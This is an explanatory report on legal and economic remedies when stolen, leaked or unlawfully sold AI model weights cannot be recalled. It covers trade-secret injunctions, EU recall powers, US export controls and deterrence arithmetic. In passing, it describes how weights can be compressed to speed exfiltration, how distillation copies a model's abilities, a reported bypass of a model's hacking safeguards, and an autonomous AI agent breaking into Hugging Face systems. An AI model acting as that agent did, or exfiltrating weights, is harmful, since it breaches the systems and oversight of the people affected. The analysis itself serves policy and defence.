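# Remedies for illicit AI model transfer when weights cannot be recalled

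## Why a copied model cannot be taken back

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model turns the text it is given into numbers, then combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next piece of text. Nearly everything the model can do comes from its weights, which are stored on disk as an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and can run the model with suitable chips. The copy works exactly as well as the original.

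Illicit transfer is any transfer of model weights, or of the abilities they hold, that breaks a law, a contract or a government order. Courts and agencies usually respond to a wrongful taking by ordering the taker to return the thing, stop using it or pay for it, and sometimes by sending the taker to prison. Ordering its return works well for a painting or a machine, which can only be in one place. But someone who takes a file can return one copy and keep another without anyone else knowing.

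### The file, and what it takes to run it

A model's file size is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes that store each one. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download), lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of them take up four bits, or half a byte, which makes 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chipmaker AMD, because the format needs extra scaling numbers and parts of the model keep a higher precision. At two bytes per parameter, a common choice for training, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. The published version fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

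Running a copied model is harder than storing it. AMD's engineers got Kimi K3 working on eight of the company's data-centre processors, with roughly 195 gigabytes of weights on each. That is far more than a home computer can handle, but a company, a university or a state could easily afford such a machine, and a holder without one can rent it. The software is freely available, so the chips are the only thing a holder needs but cannot copy. This matters for any attempt to limit the use of a model after it has been copied.

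Someone who holds a copy of a model does not have to pay what it cost to develop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are the product of all that spending on computing, data and research. In some cases, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to such threats.

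### Four routes out

Most attention goes to theft, in which an outsider breaks into the computers of the developer or a cloud host, or an employee carries the file out. Either way, the thief gets the complete model. An employee may need only a portable drive. A remote intruder has to send the weights over a network that the developer monitors, so the file's size offers some protection, though less than it seems to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, which would cut the time needed to smuggle them out from months to days. The 16-fold figure comes from a model more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3, and the times are calculated, since nobody has observed such a theft. Even so, developers probably should not rely on file size alone.

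In a leak, someone who received the weights lawfully, such as a licensed researcher or a customer's employee, passes them on. Meta's LLaMA model leaked this way in 2023. Whoever receives them has the complete file, and if the leaker posts it publicly, so does everyone who downloads it before the link stops working. There may be no break-in to investigate, since the original wrong can be a breach of contract by one unidentified person.

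In an unlawful sale or export, a developer or a firm that has bought the rights to a model willingly supplies it to a buyer whom the law forbids it to supply. One example is a company on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties who may not receive controlled US goods and technology without a licence. The buyer gets the model file and often more, such as the training code, the documentation and engineers who can explain both. Sometimes the buyer gets the whole company. But a sale also leaves a contract naming both parties and a traceable payment, which a court can use.

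Distillation differs from other kinds of transfer because the taker never obtains the original weights. He sends the model a great many questions and trains his own model on the answers. Several measures that companies and governments took in 2026 target this practice. The new model has different weights that reproduce some of the original's abilities, though Brown and colleagues note that such models typically fall well short of the one they imitate. (The work they cite is from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may have narrowed.) The taker has no copy of the original to give back. The developer can ask a court to have the new model destroyed, but that model also contains the taker's own data, computing and labour, and it is hard to say how much of it is the developer's.

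### Access and possession

Headlines also use the word "leak" for unauthorized access to a model, as they did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because it was good at finding weaknesses in software, and had given early access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their systems first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access, along with knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from the training start-up Mercor, to guess where the model was located. They had used it continuously since then, though not for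 cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Anthropic told Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Neither account suggests that anyone copied the weights. The users could query the model, but it still ran on machines they didn't control, and such access lasts only until the developer finds and closes the account. A developer can also close all accounts at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced this for two later models on the day the government's order arrived.

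Bengio and colleagues place the ways of sharing a model on a scale that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. Next come use through an app, use through the customer's own programs, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) through the developer's service, followed by open-weight models, which people download. The download is the important step because the developer can then no longer watch what users do, repair a flaw for everybody at once or withdraw the model. A holder can ignore repairs and strip out the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on his own machine.

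*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a trade in stolen access that Google's investigators call "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid account with a model provider and resell the use of it. Some victims' bills passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before someone revoked the access. The invoices show how much these victims lost, and revoking access stops the loss from growing.

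Closing an account has limits too. Someone has to notice the illicit access first, and David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. He also concluded that China must already have breached it, but that is a guess, and even if he is right, we don't know whether China had an account or the file. Closing an account also doesn't delete the answers a user has already saved. Someone who has had enough access for long enough can use those answers to train a lesser model through distillation.

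### The record of weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A year later, that statement needs a qualification because of Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers.

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 9 November it revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes that phrase from the company's post, and 林 takes "incomplete models" to mean incomplete model weights. Investigators linked the attack to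 a financially motivated criminal group. In a separate incident on 24 October, an intruder entered through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines and accessed more customer data, including datasets and what Greig calls "other AI-related data".

It is unclear how much the Fireworks intrusion shows. "Incomplete" might describe models partway through training or fragments of a file, and an intruder who reached a file may not have copied it. At least one large customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so the unfinished ones may well have been customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. The most cautious reading is that criminals have now reached unpublished weights at a commercial host, as the host itself admits, but no confirmed theft of a finished model from a leading developer has become public. In the year's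 other notable intrusion, in July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, and no theft of weights.

None of this contradicts the known leaks. The person who first passed on LLaMA had the file by permission or got it from someone who did, and Bengio and colleagues count leakage separately from theft. They also count only thefts that are both confirmed and public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may notice nothing, and a victim who does notice may keep quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors. Fireworks, which did go public and hired outside investigators, still needed about a month to establish that the intruders had reached models at all.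 Bengio and colleagues add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. I therefore don't find the nearly empty record very reassuring. Because no court has yet dealt in public with a thief of frontier weights, the evidence on remedies has to come from related cases involving other kinds of files, other technologies, and models that someone sold or trained unlawfully.

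### Four aims, and what recall depends on

A remedy can have four aims: recall, containment, compensation and deterrence. Recall means ending every unauthorised holder's possession of the weights. Containment means limiting further copying, use and profit once recall is impossible. Compensation makes up for the victim's loss. Deterrence discourages people who have not yet taken anything by making theft look likely to leave them worse off.

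A remedy that achieves one of these may do nothing for the others. Damages from an unlawful seller compensate the developer but leave the buyer with a working model. A prison sentence may deter the next thief but does not remove the stolen copy. A website that deletes an uploaded copy helps contain the model but does not compensate the developer. Even temporary containment can be worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a stolen model loses much of its commercial edge in about that time. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, does not become harmless as quickly.

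Whether recall is possible depends on how many holders there are, whether anyone knows who they are, and whether a court can reach them.

The chance of eliminating every copy of a model falls quickly as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder who receives a deletion order has a 95 per cent chance of deleting all their copies, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is then 77 per cent with five holders and 36 per cent with twenty. The 95 per cent figure is an illustrative and generous assumption. A single surviving copy is enough to undo all the deletions, because its holder can make more.

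A court can address an order to persons unknown, but it cannot punish them for ignoring it until someone identifies them. Even when the court knows who has the file, it may be unable to enforce an order against a foreign intelligence service, or against a company with no assets, staff or customers in any country that would enforce the judgment.

A public leak is the hardest case to reverse. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real barrier for casual users, but determined users can find the model elsewhere or already have a copy. They write that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". If a state steals the model, it may be the only holder, and investigators may even identify it, but no court can compel it. The state has its own reasons to keep the file secret, however, so the model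 may stay partly contained without enforcement.

Recall is uncertain even in the most favourable case, an unlawful sale to one buyer whom a court can identify and locate, and whose property it can seize. The buyer can return the drive, wipe the servers and swear that no copy remains. Inspectors can check the machines they know about, but a copy of Kimi K3 would fit on a drive in a desk drawer, so empty servers do not prove that the buyer kept nothing. The court has to rely on the buyer's fear of the consequences if a hidden copy is discovered.

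## Legal analysis: orders that try to undo a transfer

Contract law has a long-standing remedy for a sale that should never have happened, in which a court treats the contract as void and each side returns what it received. Suppose a developer sells a model's weights for $200 million to a buyer whom the law forbids it to supply. The developer returns the money and the buyer returns the file. If the buyer has secretly kept a copy, he now has both the model and his $200 million, so the remedy has left him better off than the unlawful sale did.

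Article 157 of China's Civil Code requires a party who cannot return property to pay its appraised value, and US restitution law has a similar rule. But a buyer who hands over a drive and keeps a copy of the weights appears to have returned everything, and the other side would have to prove otherwise. If both parties knew the deal was illegal, US courts often refuse to help either of them recover anything, in which case the buyer keeps the weights but cannot get the payment back.

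Voiding a deal is more effective against the parts that have not yet been performed. The buyer of a model usually also wants later versions, technical support and the engineers who built it, and the seller must stop providing them. The buyer's licence also ends, so any further use of the model is a new legal wrong. Because models become outdated quickly, losing access to the next version may hurt the buyer more than a return of the current one that may not be complete.

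### Divestment

When a buyer takes over a whole company, as Meta did with the AI company Manus, a government may order the buyer to sell it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for threats to national security. The president can block a purchase or, if it has already gone through, order the buyer to divest. The committee can still review a completed deal years later if nobody reported it.

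Divestment works when selling a business also gives up control of what it owns, as with a port. But a buyer later ordered to sell an AI developer has had months or years of lawful access to its servers, and the new owner cannot tell what the buyer copied in that time. The US government showed it was aware of this problem in August 2020, when President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to divest its US TikTok business and to certify, subject to an audit, that it had destroyed every copy of American users' data. ByteDance went to court and did not sell by the deadline, so the audit clause was not tested.

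The committee is much more useful before the transfer. It can delay a pending deal and require the buyer to stay out of the target's systems until the review ends. It has no general power over someone who only licenses or buys a file, because that is not an investment in a business. When Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018, it considered including some technology transfers to foreign partners but left them to export control.

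### Injunctions and seizure

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in US federal court. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Unpublished weights should qualify easily.

A judge can order the taker to stop using or disclosing the weights and to take active steps such as deleting them. US agencies have gone further with model deletion orders, which require the destruction of models built from unlawfully obtained material. An injunction against use can help even if the weights are never recovered, since a company that cannot sell access to a stolen model has much less reason to have it. But someone has to notice the use, which may not happen if the company runs the model only for its own staff or sells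 access under another name without showing customers the weights.

Under federal procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and is actively working with them. It doesn't bind a stranger who downloaded the same file independently. The developer would have to find that person and sue them too.

The Act also lets a judge send officers to seize a drive or a computer without warning its owner, who might otherwise hide or wipe it. Congress limited this to "extraordinary circumstances". The applicant must show that an ordinary injunction would fail because the other side would evade it, that immediate and irreparable harm is likely, and that the person targeted has the secret. The applicant must also describe what the officers should take and, as far as reasonably possible, where it is. The court keeps the property and holds a hearing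 within seven days. A victim of wrongful seizure can claim damages.

This procedure is most likely to work when an employee took a portable drive home last night and has not yet plugged it in. The developer knows his name and address, and there may still be only one copy. But even a file as large as Kimi K3 takes only hours to send, and lawyers can hardly gather the evidence, write the application and find a judge in that time. Officers who arrive the next day may recover a drive whose contents are already abroad. The drive would still be valuable as evidence.

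The Act is hard to apply to distillation. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made, is not an improper means of learning a secret under the Act. A taker who only asked the model questions and trained on the answers will argue that this was reverse engineering. The developer can reply that the taker opened accounts under false names or broke the terms of service, but this conduct concerns how the taker gained access, and courts have not yet settled how much it matters.

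### When the secret is out

Trade-secret protection ends when the information becomes generally known, even if the developer did nothing wrong. This happens if a thief posts the weights on a public site and enough people download them. A brief or obscure posting does not necessarily end protection, so a developer who gets the link removed within hours may keep its rights. A developer who acts more slowly risks the outcome of *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, where a California appeals court refused an injunction over a program that had already spread widely.

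It seems unfair that a thief can escape an injunction by publishing the secret, which makes the damage worse. Some older US decisions, beginning with a federal appeals ruling of 1936, kept a wrongdoer under a permanent injunction even after the secret had become public. Judge Learned Hand rejected that approach in 1949, and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model statute that nearly every state has adopted, mostly follows his view. A court applying the Act ends the injunction once the secret has ceased to exist, but may extend it for a reasonable period to remove the commercial advantage the wrongdoer gained, which lawyers call the head start.

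The uniform act's commentary gives an example in which B steals a secret from A, a competitor, and a court orders B not to use it. A third competitor, C, then works out the secret lawfully. B may ask the court to lift the order once B's lead over honest competitors is gone, because a longer order would punish B without protecting A. The federal act has no clause to this effect, but federal courts were already setting the length of injunctions this way in the 1960s.

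For weights, the head start is roughly the time the taker would have needed to get an equally good model honestly. Based on Bengio and colleagues' estimate of the gap between open and closed models, this is about a year at most for a taker who could otherwise have used an open model, and perhaps less for a rival laboratory. A trade-secret case can take longer than that to reach trial. The developer therefore needs a preliminary injunction, granted in the first weeks on incomplete evidence, because the final injunction may come after the lead is gone. Under the rule, the length of the ban also depends only on commercial advantage, so the model may still have a dangerous ability when the ban ends.

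After publication, a court can still order the first taker to pay damages, and he can also go to prison. The damages can cover the developer's actual loss plus any further profit the taker made, or else a reasonable royalty, and the court can double them if he acted wilfully and maliciously. The loss can include the value of the destroyed secret. For a frontier model, that might be hundreds of millions of dollars, which an individual thief will not have.

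A later recipient's liability depends on what it knew and when. A company that acquires the weights while they are still secret, knowing or having reason to know that someone stole them, is in much the same position as the thief. If it did not know, it has done nothing wrong, but using the weights after it learns they were stolen can be a violation. A developer who discovers who has their model should therefore write to the holder at once. If the holder has already built a business on the model in good faith, the court may let it keep using the model if it pays a royalty.

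Someone who downloads the weights after they have become generally known is probably not liable under trade-secret law, even if he knows they were leaked. This is the largest gap in the remedy, and I don't see a good way for courts to close it. Copyright would survive publication, but US law protects only works with a human author, and it is doubtful that weights set by a training process have one. A licence agreement binds only those who signed it, and the signer who leaked the weights often cannot be identified.

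### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act treats the problem as one of product safety. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the provider offers there binding. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

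The Act defines recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, as getting the system back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. It does not define recall separately for models. The definition works well for a model that customers use over the internet, because the provider can disable it. If the weights are on other people's machines, the provider can do little more than stop offering the download and ask everyone to delete their copies.

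After a theft, an order under Article 93 would go to the victim, because Article 93 applies to the provider, the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Ordering that company to withdraw its own service would leave the thief as the only supplier. The Commission might also treat a thief who offers the model to European customers as a provider, but it would have to find him. This approach would not work against a thief who keeps the model for himself, because he has put nothing on the market.

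### The short life of US export controls on weights

Export control, unlike the remedies above, can apply before anything has gone wrong. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on weights for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the new entry on the list of controlled goods and technology, ECCN 4E091, left out open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters of covered weights needed a licence or an exception, and the exceptions favoured companies from close allies.

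AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a database copy of the regulation, shows that the control covered weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips and still applied after someone had fine-tuned or compressed them. Data-centre operators in a special approval programme had to keep covered weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every interface, with tighter rules where an intruder could extract the weights within six months. These requirements were meant to prevent theft, and the rule offered little remedy once weights had been stolen.

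In practice, nobody had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Rescinding it took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

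Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, about the announcement. In its decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation is itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. GAO also found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force until Commerce finished repealing it. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so shipments that relied on the announcement carried some risk.

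The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the rule "has never been enforced". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the repeal deleted ECCN 4E091. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), lists the other deletions: the provision on weights produced abroad, the licence requirement, the warning to cloud companies that train models for foreign customers, and the definition of "model weights".

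As of December 2026, the US has no export-control entry for model weights. General restrictions on embargoed countries, weapons programmes, military intelligence users and companies on the Entity List still cover any item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), even one without its own entry. Selling a closed model to a listed Chinese company can therefore be a crime, while sending the same file to an ordinary company in Brazil probably needs no licence.

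The deletion has probably also removed one ground for CFIUS to review minority stakes in AI developers. CFIUS can examine certain minority stakes in companies that make "critical technologies", a category that includes items controlled for regional stability, as these weights were.

Any future licensing scheme would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. If they are, forbidding someone to publish them is a prior restraint, which US courts seldom allow. An injunction against a website that had no part in the theft would face the same objection.

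### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten, an export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, seems well suited to stolen files because it is tied to the item, whereas most remedies are tied to a person, such as the thief or the buyer. It forbids anyone to sell, transfer, finance, buy, conceal, store, use, loan or dispose of an item subject to the regulations, knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. No licence exception applies. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred, so a company cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking.

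This rule would be powerful if applied to weights. Suppose an employee sends a closed model to a company on the Entity List, which passes it to a second company, which rents computers from a third. Each company breaks the rule once it knows where the model came from, and merely keeping the file on a disk counts as storing it. A cloud host with US business would have a strong reason to drop such a customer. *Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, 2025), by lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, notes that the rule covers even destroying or moving the item. A holder who discovers that his copy was illegally transferred should therefore arguably ask the Bureau before deleting it.

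The Bureau has applied the prohibition to a whole class of products before. In May 2025 it presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910 chips had been made in violation of US rules, and warned that anyone using them anywhere might be in breach. It could issue a similar warning about a named stolen model. But a stolen model would be harder to identify than a chip, which has a maker's mark and a model number. A thief can rename the file and fine-tune the model, and prosecutors would have to prove that it was still the same one.

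Two further difficulties are more serious. General Prohibition Ten requires an earlier export violation. While ECCN 4E091 was on the books, taking a covered model out of the country without authorisation was a violation almost by definition. That formally remains true of thefts between May 2025 and November 2026, though the Bureau would have to rely on a rule it had publicly disowned. Since the repeal, whether there is a violation depends on the destination and the recipient. If criminals steal a model and take it to a country under no special restriction, they have committed several crimes but possibly no export violation, in which case the prohibition does not apply. It also does not apply if the file never leaves the United States and nobody tries to send it abroad or show it to a foreign national.

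The other difficulty is again publication. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the regulations once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section does not require the owner to be the one who made it available. On a literal reading, a thief who posts the weights for everyone releases all later holders from General Prohibition Ten. The government could reply that nobody should be able to remove an item from the regulations by committing a second wrong, and the 2025 security conditions do limit their own exemption to "intentional publication". I know of no decision on the point. In either case, a lawyer would probably advise a cloud company to stay away from the file.

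The prohibition could apply to each private transfer of a stolen model, at least where the first export was illegal, but it may stop applying once the model is public. Trade-secret law also fails at that point. The government can then control little besides the equipment. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

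### A model that never left

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and replied that it had seen only a narrow technique that turned up minor, already known flaws. It nevertheless complied by shutting off both models for everyone worldwide, and they were unavailable by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Fable alone had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

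Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Commerce Department's action the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Lawfare, the requirement takes effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. Commerce could presumably use the same tool to forbid a developer to send a named model's weights abroad, even after the loss of ECCN 4E091. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, so Commerce cannot use one against an unidentified thief.

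The legal basis was shaky. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley recalls the Bureau's long-standing position that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies similar reasoning to the order. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but they never receive the weights. Commerce might argue that access amounts to a transfer because users can distil the model. The essay replies that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

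A transfer of the weights would have been a much easier case for Commerce, since the essay accepts that this is probably a release of technology. The government's legal argument was therefore weakest in the situation where its order worked best. Anthropic disagreed with the order, but it controlled access to the models and had staff, customers and property in the United States that it could not put at risk. If someone had already copied Fable's weights, that copy would have kept running that night despite the order.

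The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that inspectors can count. The June order suggests that this is slightly too narrow, because a developer is also a very effective chokepoint for as long as it alone holds the weights.

The order was also easy to reverse. Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of US cybersecurity firms in late June, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable was due to be available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke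 its commitments.

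## Theory: deterrence when nothing can be returned

A court that cannot get a stolen model back may still be able to deter future thefts, depending on how a thief's likely gain compares with what he risks. Jeremy Bentham analysed this comparison in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 essay) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to benefit more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. The theory can work even if criminals calculate badly, as long as they offend less when punishment becomes more likely or more severe, which nearly every other theory of crime also predicts.

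### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a company can obtain a stolen model. Let G be its gain in dollars compared with the best lawful alternative, such as buying a licence or using an open-weight model. The authorities catch and punish the company with probability p. It then pays a penalty S and loses a share r of the gain, because a court makes it hand over the model, stop using it or give up the profits. Otherwise, it keeps the whole gain.

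On average, the company gains G − p(S + rG). The threat of punishment deters it when this figure is below zero, which means that p(S + rG) must be greater than G. Dividing by p and moving rG to the other side gives the condition for deterrence:

S > G(1/p − r)

Suppose a transfer yields a gain of $500 million and carries a 25 per cent chance of punishment. If a court can recover 80 per cent of the gain, the penalty must exceed $500 million × (4 − 0.8), or $1.6 billion, to deter it. If the court can recover nothing, the penalty must exceed $2 billion. Doubling the chance of punishment to 50 per cent halves the penalty needed without recovery to $1 billion.

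| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed if the court recovers 80% of the gain | Penalty needed if it recovers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.6 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $600 million | $1 billion |
| 90% | $156 million | $556 million |

Losing recovery adds $400 million to the necessary penalty in every row. That is a small addition when thieves seldom face punishment, but it more than triples the penalty when they nearly always do. The true probability of punishment for weight theft is unknown but probably low, since a theft can go unnoticed. If it is low, poor detection weakens deterrence more than losing recovery does. In the 25 per cent example, raising the chance of punishment to just over 31 per cent would offset the court's inability to recover anything.

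Recovery alone cannot deter anyone who has some chance of escaping. If S is zero, the company at worst ends up where it started.

The share r can also be above zero when recall fails, because a court that cannot find every copy may still be able to take the profits. It can also be low when recall succeeds. Suppose a model earns its holder money at a steady rate for a year, until better models replace it. If a court gets every copy back after nine months but does not take the profits already made, it recovers only a quarter of the gain.

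Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, base the penalty on the harm done instead of the offender's gain. Their basic formula divides the harm by the probability of punishment, so a theft that does $1 billion of harm calls for a $4 billion fine if thieves pay one time in four. An offender facing this fine goes ahead only if he gains more than everyone else loses, which is acceptable under their theory. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society places any value on a criminal's gain. Stigler's view seems better for model weights, because a company that values a model more than its developer does can offer to buy a licence.

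The two approaches differ most when the model is dangerous. A criminal might pay $5 million for a model that helps him do $1 billion of damage to other people's computers. A penalty just large enough to outweigh the seller's gain would be far smaller than one based on the harm.

### Why governments cannot simply raise the penalty

If offenders care only about the average result, a government can halve its spending on detection, double the penalty and deter just as many people. Becker shows that on this assumption the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely severely. Such a policy would be useful against the theft of model weights, because stolen weights are hard to trace.

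One objection is that deterrence depends on offenders' attitude to risk. For people who enjoy risk, a higher chance of conviction deters more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty, while the opposite holds for people who dislike risk. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in US states that usually found a larger effect from the chance of conviction. Those crimes included burglary and car theft in the 1960s, so the results are a weak guide to how a company's board would decide whether to use a stolen model. Directors with a valuable business to lose may well fear a small chance of ruin more than a burglar does.

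Very heavy penalties can also reduce the chance of conviction, since, as Becker notes, judges and juries may be unwilling to impose them. Mistakes by the courts weaken deterrence further. Polinsky and Shavell point out that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because it makes obeying the law less rewarding. Suppose the authorities investigate 25 per cent of companies, whether guilty or innocent, and courts convict 80 per cent of the guilty companies investigated and 10 per cent of the innocent. Breaking the law then raises an investigated company's chance of conviction by only 70 percentage points. With no recovery, the penalty needed to deter in the $500 million example rises from $2 billion to almost $2.9 billion.

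Such mistakes could happen with models, since two companies that train on similar data can end up with similar products. A reliable fingerprint, which lets an owner recognise a copy, would help convict the guilty and clear the innocent.

### Takers who cannot pay

A fine cannot take more than the offender has. If a company is worth $1 billion and faces a 25 per cent chance of punishment, the threat of losing everything deters it from thefts that would gain it up to $250 million. If a court could also recover 80 per cent of the gain, the limit would be about $313 million. Recall is therefore worth more when the penalty is already the largest the authorities can collect. A taker can deliberately reduce what they can collect by putting the model in a new company with no other assets.

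To deter an employee who could sell the weights for $5 million, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million at the same odds, which few employees could pay. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining offenders until their money runs out and only then adding prison, because prison costs the public money while fines bring money in. For most individual thieves, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from prison.

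Longer prison sentences add less deterrence than their length suggests, because people care less about distant years. If a thief discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a twenty-year sentence seems less than 40 per cent worse to him than a ten-year one. Criminals probably discount the future more heavily, and Polinsky and Shavell add that the first years in prison may be the worst. To deter employees, a government would therefore probably do better to spend money on more investigators than on lengthening sentences that are already long.

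### Leakers and states

Some people would leak a model without being paid, because they think everyone should have it or because they are angry with their employer. Becker's formula covers them, since it treats the offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", but a court cannot take back the satisfaction. For such a leaker, r is zero from the moment he posts the file, and an order to surrender profits takes nothing from him. He may still fear prison or the end of his career. Someone who hopes to be admired as a martyr is harder to deter, because a public trial may be part of what he wants.

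No court can collect a fine from a foreign intelligence service, so the penalty would have to take another form, such as sanctions, expelled diplomats or retaliation in kind. The deterrence model still applies in principle, but nobody can estimate the numbers with any confidence, and the gain may be a military advantage that the state would not give up for money. Prosecutors can charge individual officers, who then cannot safely travel to many countries, but this may not change their government's decision. Deterrence probably works better on private companies that supply or help such a service, provided they have foreign customers or bank accounts to lose.

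### Whether anyone will bother to punish

So far p has combined the chance that investigators identify the taker with the chance that someone then punishes him. If investigators identify half of all takers but the government pursues only half of those, the combined chance is 25 per cent and half of the detection work is wasted. In the main example, with no recovery, the necessary penalty is then $2 billion, instead of the $1 billion that would be enough if the government pursued every taker identified.

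The developer and the government may have good reasons to lose interest in a case. A trial costs money, may reveal secrets and cannot bring the weights back. The developer may prefer a quiet settlement, and the government may drop the prosecution in exchange for something else it wants from the taker's home country. Each choice can make sense in the individual case, but future thieves will notice the pattern.

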